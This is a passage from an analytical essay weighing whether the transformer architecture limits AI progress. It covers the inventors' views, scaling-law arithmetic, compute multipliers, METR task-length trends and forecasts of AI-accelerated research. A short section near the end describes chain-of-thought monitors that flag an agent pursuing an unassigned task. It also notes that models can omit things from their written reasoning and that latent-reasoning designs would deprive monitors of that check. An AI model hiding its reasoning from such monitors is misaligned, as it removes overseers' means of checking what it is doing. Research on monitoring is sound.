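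People have also credited Shazeer with a remark he may not have made in this conversation, about building new model architectures. At the end, the host asked what everyone was working on outside their jobs. In the Transcript Desk's version, Shazeer answers that he was just trying to make the model smarter, and Vinyals adds, "And building some new model architectures." But the speaker labels are unreliable, since a joke about having twins is attributed to Vinyals in one place and to Shazeer in another. The remark could be Shazeer's, Vinyals's joke about Shazeer, or Vinyals's description of his own work.

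Shazeer took charge of OpenAI's architecture research a few weeks later, which is better evidence that he considers architecture worth improving, though it doesn't show whether he wants to replace the transformer. Another speaker in the same conversation, whom the transcript identifies as Kavukcuoglu, argued that existing architectures still had much more capacity than anyone was using. He said current models weren't much bigger than those of three or four years earlier but could do far more.

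### Vaswani on what models learn before reinforcement learning

On the 2024 panel, Vaswani said that models need feedback from the world. His company, Essential AI, later studied how far they could get without it. In 2025, he and his colleagues there published "Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training". Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Many researchers thought that models learned to notice and correct their own mistakes mainly in the next stage, through reinforcement learning.

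Vaswani's team planted errors in chains of thought and tested whether a model could still reach the right answer. In a made-up example, a problem asks how many pencils are in three boxes of twelve, and the planted reasoning gives 38. A model that continues from there will get the answer wrong unless it checks the multiplication and corrects the total to 36. The team tested versions of a model saved at different points in pre-training to find out when this ability appeared.

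Self-correction appeared early and improved steadily. OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, showed some self-correction on all six of the team's sets of tasks. This fits Kaiser's observation that a reasoning model has to be built from a model that has already learned from a lot of text. Reinforcement learning may be strengthening a behavior that the model learned from text in which people correct themselves.

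The finding supports the claim that ordinary training can still improve transformers. It doesn't show that pre-training alone could produce a model as good as o1, since correcting a planted mistake is easier than solving a long problem from the beginning. The team also didn't compare architectures, so its results don't show whether another design would learn the same habit from less text.

### Gomez, Uszkoreit, Polosukhin and Parmar

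Gomez's complaints about wasted memory and computation suit his business, because Cohere sells models to companies that pay for every answer and may want to run the model on their own machines. These customers benefit from a smaller model with the same abilities, whether or not it brings AGI closer.

His idea of reusing parameters to make models ten times smaller would reduce the memory such a customer needs, but not the computation. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB and needs at least two 80 GB chips. A model with 7 billion takes up 14 GB and fits on one chip. But if the smaller model runs each of its layers ten times, it does as much computation as the larger one, and the experiments with looped transformers suggest its output would also be somewhat worse.

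Reasoning models can do much of what Uszkoreit asked for on the panel, and they didn't require a new architecture. He said reasoning was the next step, but it's unclear whether he thought it would be enough for AGI or only necessary. At Inceptive, he can use transformers to design medicines without answering that question.

Polosukhin's example of "2+2" was a point about efficiency. It was never an argument that transformers couldn't solve hard problems.

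Parmar missed the panel. Her job at Anthropic doesn't show what she thinks, because someone could work there while believing any of the four claims or none. The table therefore lists no position for her, but this doesn't mean that she agrees with her former colleagues or that she has never spoken about the subject.

### Where the eight stand

The entries are interpretations, since none of the authors has answered all four questions in these terms. "Not addressed" means only that the author's statements from the years in the second column don't address the claim.

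| Author | Statements from | Enough for further gains? | Enough for AGI by scaling alone? | Enough for AGI with new training and tools? | Most efficient design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | 2025 | Yes | Doubtful | Possibly, if models can learn from uncheckable data | Not addressed |
| Shazeer | 2025–2026 | Yes | Not addressed | Leans yes | Leans no |
| Jones | 2025–2026 | Yes | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | No |
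| Vaswani | 2024–2025 | Leans yes | Leans no | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Gomez | 2024 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | No |
| Uszkoreit | 2024 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Wanted reasoning, but didn't say it would be enough | No |
| Polosukhin | 2024 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | No |
| Parmar | Not placed | Not placed | Not placed | Not placed | Not placed |

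Kaiser is labeled "doubtful" because of what he said about how much data and money it would take to keep adding layers. Vaswani's "leans no" label is based on a single remark about feedback from the world. Shazeer is labeled "leans yes" because he expects rapid acceleration, and "leans no" because of his comments on memory.

None of the eight has clearly reversed a position, but three have changed what they emphasise. In 2024 Shazeer complained that models were too small and too cheap. By 2026 he was asking how they could learn more from each example. Kaiser regretted on the panel that language models couldn't revise their work as people do. A year and a half later, after helping to build models that can check and correct their reasoning, he was more concerned with what models could learn from. Jones already doubted in 2024 that the transformer was the most powerful design, but he later changed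 how he spent his own time.

Kaiser, Shazeer and Jones now all regard current AI's need for so much data as a basic weakness. Jones wants a new design to fix it, while Kaiser suspects the solution is to change how the whole system learns. Shazeer has not said publicly which approach he expects to work.

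## What would an architectural limit change in forecasts of AI capability?

The effect on forecasts depends on the kind of limit. If today's designs are inefficient, finding a better one would bring forward the expected dates for new capabilities by months or a few years. If today's designs can't achieve some capability with any amount of computing power, its date depends on when someone finds a replacement. Most forecasts extend past trends without treating architecture separately, so they don't directly include either kind of limit.

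### What a new architecture can change in the scaling law

The formula that researchers fitted to looped transformers and hybrids comes from a 2022 study. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers of different sizes and summarised the results in what people now call the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they built with it:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

As before, L is the prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Hoffmann's team published values for the constants, but Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these did not fit the team's own results. They reconstructed 245 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published chart, set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again:

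L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The original team's fitting program stopped before it reached the best-fitting values. The old constants implied that developers should train a model on about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected ones give about 20, the ratio the team had used for Chinchilla. The corrected values are still rough, since the standard error of B is 1,293, more than half of B.

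By this formula, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has an error of 1.974. E accounts for 1.817 of that, and the limits on size and data account for the other 0.157. Ten times as much computation, split evenly between parameters and tokens, cuts the 0.157 to 0.104, and another tenfold increase cuts it to 0.069. Each increase helps less than the last, but the error keeps falling towards E. Most of E comes from the text rather than the model, because no reader can always guess an author's next word.

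A new architecture can lower A and B. When a developer splits computation in the best way, the error above E is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.178. Lowering both A and B by 10 per cent would therefore cut the computation needed to reach any given error by a factor of about 1.8. This factor, called the compute multiplier, would be the same for small and large models.

A new architecture can also have larger exponents, so that each increase in computation helps it more. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and small LSTMs, which are older recurrent networks. The error above E was proportional to computation to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers. With those exponents, the multiplier is proportional to the transformer's computation to the power 0.39 (0.093/0.067 − 1), so it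 grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in that computation. The table compares this with a design that only has better constants, starting both from a made-up multiplier of 3.

| Computation used by the new design | Multiplier with better constants | Multiplier with larger exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 3 | 3 |
| 10 units | 3 | 7 |
| 100 units | 3 | 18 |
| 1,000 units | 3 | 44 |

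On present evidence, the Allen Institute's hybrids resemble the design with better constants, since their exponents did not reliably differ from the transformer's.

Architectures could also differ in E. If one design could never learn some pattern in language, its error would level off above that of a design that could. Scaling alone would never bring the first design's error down to the second's, and Gundlach and colleagues note that the multiplier may then be undefined. But some limits might never show up in the formula, because a model's error on existing text doesn't measure whether it can keep learning after its release.

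Projections from the Chinchilla formula also become less reliable the further they extend beyond the data used to fit it. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative and tests both formulas on results far outside the fitted range. In one test the Chinchilla formula's error was six times the alternative's, but in another, with a fuller set of results to fit, the two errors were about equal.

### What a multiplier is worth in months

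Suppose developers increase the computation in their largest training runs fivefold every year. A new design with a multiplier of m gives them at once what they would otherwise have had to wait for:

months = 12 × ln(m) / ln(5)

The last column of the table uses 4.1 instead of 5, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues take for notable models.

| Multiplier | Months gained at fivefold growth | Months gained at 4.1-fold growth |
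|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (roughly the hybrid's saving) | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 17 | 20 |
| 100 | 34 | 39 |

A more efficient architecture would give a one-time gain, after which progress would continue at its old speed from a higher level. If growth is fivefold a year, a threefold gain would move a forecast of AGI from January 2035 to May 2034, and a tenfold gain would move it to August 2033. If critics are right only that the transformer is inefficient, forecasts would shift by this much.

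Forecasters usually assume steady gains in algorithmic efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates in which the computation needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, so efficiency grows about three- or fourfold a year. If computing power grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, "effective" computation, the product of the two, grows fifteenfold. If the efficiency gains stopped completely, effective computation would still grow fivefold a year, and progress that now takes 12 months would take about 20.

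These estimates are very uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds published figures from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author guesses about ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At ten times a year, the same loss would lengthen 12 months to 29.

### How much past progress came from the transformer?

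One influential estimate held that better methods made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To try to find out which methods were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements such as gates, rotary positions and newer training schedules from a small modern transformer. Most had made training less than twice as efficient. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient. This is less than the 21.7 times they got by multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements overlap.

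They then trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters. At an error that was easy to reach, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and at a harder one it needed 29 times as much. They extended the two curves to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated the gains at that scale:

- moving from LSTMs to early transformers: 352 times
- balancing parameters and training text in the Chinchilla way: 3.7 times
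- all the other changes they counted: 2.6 times

The product is about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, credit is usually divided in proportion to their logarithms, which gives the move to transformers 72 per cent. This is the best quantitative support for Jones's view of research, because one change of architecture contributed more than many years of adjustments. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on finding new architectures.

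But the figure of 352 extrapolates results from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI points out. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent either way, while keeping the error they had measured at small scale, the total of 3,360 ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTM at larger sizes, since researchers have spent far longer learning how to scale transformers.

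If the transformer's main advantage was its larger scaling exponents, its successor may be hard to recognise. A design could look ordinary in a small experiment, or even slightly worse, and still outperform the transformer at a thousand times the size. Shazeer's plan to test many ideas cheaply would work only if researchers compared how fast each design improves with size, not just its result in one small test.

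The same effect can mislead forecasters. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The series becomes about 63 per cent more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Someone who extends the trend against the LSTM is treating the benefit of bigger budgets as if it came from new discoveries.

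Progress since 2019 may owe more to data than to design. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel trained small models on different combinations of model recipes and text collections from different years. From 2019 to 2025, better text produced a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. All the recipes were transformers, so the test could not capture a change as large as the introduction of the transformer in 2017. Patel also thinks the test undervalues the recipes, whose main contribution was to keep very large training runs from breaking down. A forecaster who accepted his figures without adjustment would expect progress to slow only a little if researchers stopped improving the transformer, and more if they ran out of good text.

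### Forecasts that extend a trend

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known trend in AI capability. It measures how long skilled people need for software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives lengths of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, reports a later figure of about 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

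*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January 2026 update, reports that the length now grows about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Starting from 16 hours, another year of growth would bring it to 160 hours (a month of full-time work) at the faster rate, or 48 hours (a little over a week) at the slower one.

METR has trouble measuring the newest models because they solve almost all of its tasks, as *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges. Lee notes that the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, leaves out some new models.

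The tasks are also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists several differences that METR acknowledges. A program can score every task, none involves other people or AI agents, and few penalise a mistake heavily. Marcus adds that a 50 per cent success rate is a low standard.

Architecture affects this forecast only through the models' results. As far as outsiders know, the models on the chart are transformers, with whatever changes their developers have made. Extending the line therefore assumes that developers will keep finding improvements as valuable as reasoning was. If the critics are right about a limit, the line must bend somewhere, but METR's data don't indicate where.

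Epoch's Capabilities Index has a similar weakness. It combines many tests into one score, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of METR's task length at an 80 per cent success rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. A forecaster using the earlier trend would have underestimated progress, which accelerated because of a training method that did not change the architecture.

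Naam compares such trends with records of real work. He calculates from the companies' data that, at an 80 per cent success rate, models at OpenAI could handle research tasks of about 16 minutes and models at Google about 9. Estimates based on Epoch's index and METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the difference arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, which may be up to ten times as long as an expert in the particular job would take. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

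This is good evidence against reading task lengths literally. It is only weak evidence of an architectural limit, since unclear instructions and faulty tools also make real work harder. (Naam raised OpenAI's published figure to allow for both, but nobody knows exactly how much they matter.)

### Forecasts in which AI speeds up research

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, adds feedback to the trend because each generation of models helps build the next. According to Naam, the original scenario had models completing, by late 2026, tasks that take people months and, by the end of 2027, tasks that take people more than a year. Its creators have since updated the forecast.

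In models of this kind, much depends on how far extra research effort improves efficiency. Suppose AI systems do all the research. If doubling the total effort so far more than doubles their productivity, they will need less time to double the total again, and progress will accelerate. If it less than doubles their productivity, each doubling will take longer than the last. Epoch AI reports estimates both above and below that threshold.

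Gundlach and colleagues criticise forecasts such as *AI 2027* for assuming that efficiency improves smoothly whatever the computing budget. If the largest gains appear only in very large training runs, a million automated researchers with a fixed number of chips could not achieve them. To allow for this, modellers would have to make efficiency depend on computing power as well as research effort. They would have to make a bigger change if the architecture's capabilities levelled off, because the feedback between better AI and faster research would stop until the automated researchers found a new design. Epoch AI considers the overall effect on the chance of runaway progress unclear.

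A shortage of data could also slow the feedback. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines this possibility, including the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job. It concludes that such shortages would slow the acceleration but not prevent it.

There is now some evidence that the feedback has begun. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending explains much of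 the acceleration.

METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This finding bears directly on the critics' case, but METR said it was not confident in it and had changed its mind several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check the finding because Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

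### Expert panels

People on a forecasting panel are asked for a date or a probability and have to weigh architecture for themselves. An expert might think there is a 50 per cent chance that current designs are enough for AGI. If she gives AGI a 60 per cent chance by a certain date if they are enough and a 20 per cent chance if they are not, her overall forecast is 40 per cent. Convincing proof of an architectural limit should lower it to 20 per cent.

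A colleague with the same two estimates who already put the chance of such a limit at 90 per cent would have answered 24 per cent and should move by only four points. A panel's median doesn't show how likely its members already thought a limit was, so anyone who lowers the panel's forecast because of the critics' arguments may be counting those arguments twice.

### Would a limit make progress stall soon?

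People have expected AI progress to stall before. In late 2024, headlines declared scaling dead, and GPT-4.5 disappointed many users when it came out in February 2025, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls. Developers were apparently getting less than they had hoped from larger runs of ordinary training. Reasoning models then brought rapid progress through a different method.

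A ceiling also affects progress very little while a model is far below it. If a design could never handle tasks longer than 1,000 hours, and its task length followed the S-shaped curve common in biology, measurements at regular intervals might be 10, 20, 38, 74, 138, 242 and 390 hours. The first few steps look like steady doubling. With a margin of error as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, nobody could tell this curve from one with no ceiling until quite late.

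Progress may slow for reasons unrelated to architecture. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A developer that uses 1 per cent of its computing budget for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold by raising the share to half. After that, the amount can grow little faster than the budget itself. A slowdown alone would therefore not show that the transformer had reached its limit.

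### Would the need for a new design make AGI distant?

Sam Altman predicts that AGI will come soon, but he has also said "I bet there is another new architecture to find", according to Marcus in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. Altman expected it to improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, and advised using AI to help find it.

Marcus publicised the remark in March 2026, but Altman probably made it in February at TreeHacks, a student programming event at Stanford. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that he told second-year students there, "you will graduate into a world with AGI in it". Those students would normally graduate in 2028.

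Marcus treats the bet as an admission that AGI requires a breakthrough. In the words Marcus quotes, however, Altman said that a much better design probably exists, which is close to what Jones says, and did not say that AGI has to wait for it. Marcus's observation that Altman did not claim to have found such a design is better supported. Altman also has a financial interest in short timelines, so his prediction is not strong evidence that AGI is near, but it does show that believing AGI is near is compatible with believing a much better design probably exists.

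If the new design matched the transformer's estimated gain of 352 times, it would be worth about three years and eight months of computing growth at fivefold a year. At the smallest sizes Gundlach and colleagues tested, where the gain was 7.9 times, it would be worth only 15 months. Developers would get the larger benefit only by training very large models.

The length of the search matters more. If researchers have a 20 per cent chance each year of finding the design they need, they will wait five years on average. If AI let them do two years' work in one, the yearly chance would rise to 36 per cent and the average wait would fall to less than three years. The need for a new design would then delay AGI, but not by decades. With a 2 per cent chance each year, doubling the speed of research would still leave an average wait of about 25 years.

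Nobody knows which of these numbers is closer to the truth, and current AI systems have not shown that they can make this kind of discovery. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human volunteers had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an advanced entry. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved on it by about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The contest's maintainer thought most of the models' ideas were usable but many were unoriginal.

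Improving a heavily optimised program is a hard test, and newer models may do better. But METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic on well-defined tasks, and inventing an architecture is not a well-defined task. AI could greatly speed up the experiments, and people might still have to come up with the unusual idea.

### Do past trends rule out a limit?

The long record of improvement includes a change of architecture, so it gives less assurance that improvement will continue without another. If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, a forecaster in 2016 who extended the trend in efficiency would have been correct only because someone invented the transformer the following year. A forecaster who extends the trend today may likewise be assuming an invention that nobody has made yet.

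Trends in test scores also give no information about abilities that the tests don't measure. METR's tasks would not show whether a model can learn a job over several months, or whether it can learn from problems without checkable answers, which is Kaiser's main worry. Scores could keep rising even if models remained weak in either area.

The trends are still some evidence about future capability, since they have continued despite several predictions of a stall. The burden is therefore on critics to name a task that models will continue to fail and a date by which the failure should be obvious. Unless they do, a forecaster can reasonably follow the trend for the next year or two and allow for much more uncertainty after that.

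### Reasoning that people cannot read

Some candidates for a better design would make models harder to supervise. Developers can now read a model's chain of thought, or have another model read it, for signs that the model is doing something it shouldn't. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes experiments in which a monitoring model reviewed an agent's actions and flagged those that served a task other than the assigned one. METR also measured the effect of showing the monitor the agent's reasoning. A model can leave things out of its written reasoning, but reading it is one of the few direct ways of checking what the model is trying to do. A looped model, or any other design that keeps its intermediate steps as vectors, would leave the monitor less reasoning to read, or none. A developer who adopted such a design for a compute multiplier of 3 would gain about eight months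 of progress and could lose that check.

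## How much weight should the inventors' opinions carry?

The inventors' opinions are good evidence about where the transformer wastes computation and memory, but much weaker evidence about whether AGI needs a different design. Their departures from Google are almost no evidence on either question. Other prominent doubters, such as Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, mostly object to how developers train models. The best-known survey on the subject did not include a question about the transformer.

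### What does leaving a company prove?

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a resignation can reveal about someone's opinion:

odds after = odds before × P(leaves, if a doubter) / P(leaves, if not)

Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers, and 400 of them doubt that the transformer is enough for AGI. In one year, 15 per cent of the doubters and 12 per cent of the others leave. The odds that a researcher is a doubter are 400 to 600, or 0.67. For a researcher who left, the odds are 15/12 times as high, or 0.83, which is a probability of 45 per cent. The table continues this example, and all the numbers are invented.

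| What the researcher does | Doubters | Others | Share who are doubters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at the laboratory | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Leaves within the year | 60 | 72 | 45% |
| Leaves and blames the architecture | 15 | 3 | 83% |
| Also spends years building another | 10 | 1 | 91% |

Knowing that an inventor left changes the estimate of their opinion by only five points, because people with either opinion leave at nearly the same rate. Knowing the reason they gave for leaving changes it much more. A few people who are content with the transformer might still blame it while raising money for a start-up, but hardly any would then spend years on an alternative.

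None of the eight authors blamed the architecture for any of their nine departures, so those departures belong in the second row. Jones's later decision to spend far less time on transformers is better evidence of his beliefs than his resignation.

People also make this inference in the other direction. In *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Patel asked Sutskever why a co-founder of his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), would leave for Meta if SSI was making breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that Meta had tried to buy SSI while SSI was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. He had refused, but the co-founder had in a sense accepted, which let him turn a lot of his stake into cash. Nobody else from SSI joined Meta. Sutskever has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, but it is plausible. His own exit from OpenAI needs the same caution. He left after the brief ouster of its chief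 executive, Sam Altman (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025), so a quarrel over how to run the company could explain his exit even if he had no doubts about scaling.

Jerry Tworek's case is much clearer. He ran OpenAI's reasoning models team and left in January 2026 after nearly seven years. He told colleagues that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He then founded Core Automation. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* says the company is developing new learning methods and architectures meant to scale better than transformers. If he continues this work, he belongs in the last row.

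Even founding SSI may have cost Sutskever less than it seems. The company raised $3 billion before it had a product, and when investors pay for research, they bear most of the loss if it fails. Turning down Meta's offer probably cost him more, so it is a stronger sign of his belief.

### Are eight authors eight witnesses?

Even when we know what someone believes, the belief may be wrong. Suppose a serious limit in the transformer would make a well-informed researcher 1.5 times as likely to doubt the architecture. Starting from even odds, one doubter raises the chance of a limit to 60 per cent. Eight independent doubters would raise it to 96 per cent, because each multiplies the odds by 1.5.

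The eight authors are not independent. They worked on the same experiments in the same months, and they have read much the same research since. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent estimates a group of n correlated ones is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two estimates. If ρ is 0.5, eight estimates are worth about 1.8 independent ones. The formula is for averages, so it is only a rough guide when applied to doubts, but it would reduce the 96 per cent to about 67 per cent.

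The eight inventors also don't all doubt the same thing. Jones, Gomez, Uszkoreit and Polosukhin have clearly said or implied that the transformer is not the most efficient design. In the statements covered here, none of the eight denies that it could lead to AGI with new training methods and tools.

The wider group of critics shares arguments too. Jones, Kaiser and Sutskever have all compared a person learning to drive with a self-driving car or a model, and Sutskever credits LeCun with the point. When Tworek explained his views, he cited those of Sutskever, his former boss. The driving comparison may be a good one, but the fact that four people have made it adds little support.

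### What does inventing a design teach?

The inventors know which variants they tried and which choices they made for speed, so Jones's account of fitting the transformer to Google's chips is useful. Their complaints about wasted memory and computation were also sound, and developers have since reduced much of the memory waste.

The inventors learned less about what a very large transformer could do than about the design itself. The biggest model in the 2017 paper had 213 million parameters. Sutskever told Patel that no experiment in the paper used more than 64 chips, which he guessed equal about two of today's. Shazeer and Kaiser knew the design equally well, yet they disagreed about Shazeer's plan to replace Google's search index with one huge transformer. Shazeer turned out to be much closer to the truth, but anyone relying on the inventors' opinions in 2017 would have had to choose between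 his view and Kaiser's.

Research on forecasting is another reason for caution. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political experts over about two decades. He reported in 2005 that they did little better than simple rules, such as assuming recent trends would continue, and that the more famous experts tended to do worse. His subjects were not engineers, so the result may not fully apply to the transformer's inventors. Other psychologists have found that expert intuition is most reliable where people get quick, clear feedback on many similar judgements.

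An AI researcher who changes a layer learns within days or weeks whether the change helped. Nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting AGI, so it makes sense to trust Shazeer's judgement about the next attention layer much more than his prediction that the world economy will grow a hundredfold.

### Who gains from which opinion?

Most of the critics have a commercial interest in their criticism. Jones says that research freedom helps Sakana hire, and Gomez's customers want smaller models. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, builds an alternative to language models, and Core Automation does something similar. SSI's valuation depends on investors believing both that current methods lack something and that Sutskever may know what it is. He told Patel that he has many opinions about the missing principle but that circumstances prevent him from discussing it. Such secrecy is normal for a company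 with competitors, but it means outsiders can't check the idea.

People on the other side have at least as much at stake. Fortune (2025), in a report from the news agency AFP, points out that predictions of imminent AGI help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware and energy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* that AI companies had invested too much to admit a mistake and could only "double down". Shazeer and Parmar work for companies of this kind. (Russell is an academic, and academics can rarely afford to train the largest models. They would gain influence if size mattered less.)

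Money also affects what researchers work on. Tworek said in an exit interview that AI salaries had become "pretty crazy". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, researchers therefore avoid anything that might cost them their jobs and look for quick results. This supports Jones's account of why large laboratories explore so little, although Tworek was about to start a competing laboratory when he said it.

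A claim can be true even if it serves the speaker's interest, but admissions against that interest are more valuable, and there are several on each side. Hassabis has said that AGI may need "one or two big innovations", according to the post *AGI, ASI, A*I*. In May 2026 Oriol Vinyals, a co-leader of Google's Gemini, said models still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, as The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports. On the other side, Jones admits that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all the code for a project he had once abandoned, and Sutskever expects current methods to keep improving for some time. These admissions are much closer to one another than the headlines are, and together they describe models that are useful and getting better but learn poorly from experience.

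Sutskever's emphasis has changed along with his job. When Sutskever was still chief scientist of OpenAI, Patel interviewed him and gave one section the heading "New ideas are overrated". By 2025 Sutskever was complaining that AI had more companies than ideas. Either his new employer or several more years of evidence could explain the change.

### Is the complaint about architecture or training?

The best-known doubters outside the eight mostly want to change how models learn, and some of them could do it with transformers.

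| Critic | Now at | Main complaint | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | AMI Labs | Language models don't learn how the world works or how to act in it | Mostly training |
| Sutskever | SSI | Models generalise far worse than people | Training, as far as he has explained |
| Tworek | Core Automation | Every laboratory refines the same design, and models can't learn continuously | Both |
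| Chollet | ARC Prize | Language models can't handle problems unlike their training data | Unclear |

In February 2025, when he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun told AFP that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, as Fortune reported. His alternative is JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture. A language model predicts the missing data itself, one token at a time, while JEPA predicts a compressed description of it. If x is the visible part of a video and y is a hidden part, training reduces the error

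‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

E is a network that turns a piece of video into a vector, and P is a network that predicts one vector from the other. The system doesn't have to guess how every leaf on a tree will move, because E can leave the leaves out. (E could also cheat by giving every video the same vector, which would make the error zero, so developers need safeguards against this.)

Although the A in JEPA stands for "architecture", JEPA mainly changes what the network learns to predict. Its encoder and predictor can both be transformers, as they are in Meta's V-JEPA 2. The V-JEPA 2 paper describes a robot that used the model to move objects it had never seen before. LeCun also wants a second system that acts, learns from the consequences and applies the lessons elsewhere. He could be completely right about language models without the transformer being at fault.

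Sutskever thinks the fundamental problem is generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to something different. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career.

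He suspects that companies unintentionally make the problem worse. They choose reinforcement learning tasks inspired by the tests they want their models to pass, so scores rise faster than usefulness. He gave the example of a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when someone points out the second.

Kavukcuoglu objected to Shazeer that evolution trained people before birth, and Sutskever also has a partial answer to this. He accepts that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing and moving. But our ancestors had no use for mathematics or programming, and people learn those reliably too. He concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning. Evolution could still have supplied that method, but his argument makes a large store of inherited knowledge a less likely explanation.

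Sutskever discussed one remedy, a value function, which estimates during a task how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece can learn from the mistake without finishing the game. A model with a good value function could likewise abandon a bad line of reasoning after 1,000 steps and learn not to start it again. This addresses Kaiser's complaint that a simple reward strengthens useless steps along with useful ones. But Sutskever doesn't think a value function is the missing principle, because a model could learn the same things without one, but more slowly.

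He said human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to copy and could matter for architecture.

Tworek's view is the closest to Jones's. When asked whether the transformer was the last architecture, he answered, "I'm pretty sure it isn't". He thinks the transformer can still improve but is more interested in researching entirely new designs. He still expects AGI by 2029, and says it requires continual learning and the ability to perceive through several senses. The Decoder does not report that he considers a new architecture a requirement.

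Russell makes the most direct attack on the architecture. He told Live Science that current methods train huge feedforward circuits, in which information passes from input to output without looping back. He argued that such circuits have to be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly, so they need vast amounts of data and still have gaps. His evidence was that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs. His argument resembles the theorists' result about networks with a fixed number of layers and has the same weakness, because a reasoning model feeds its own output back in as text. The best-known of the beaten programs, KataGo, was not a transformer, so his objection applies to much of deep learning.

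### What did the AAAI survey find?

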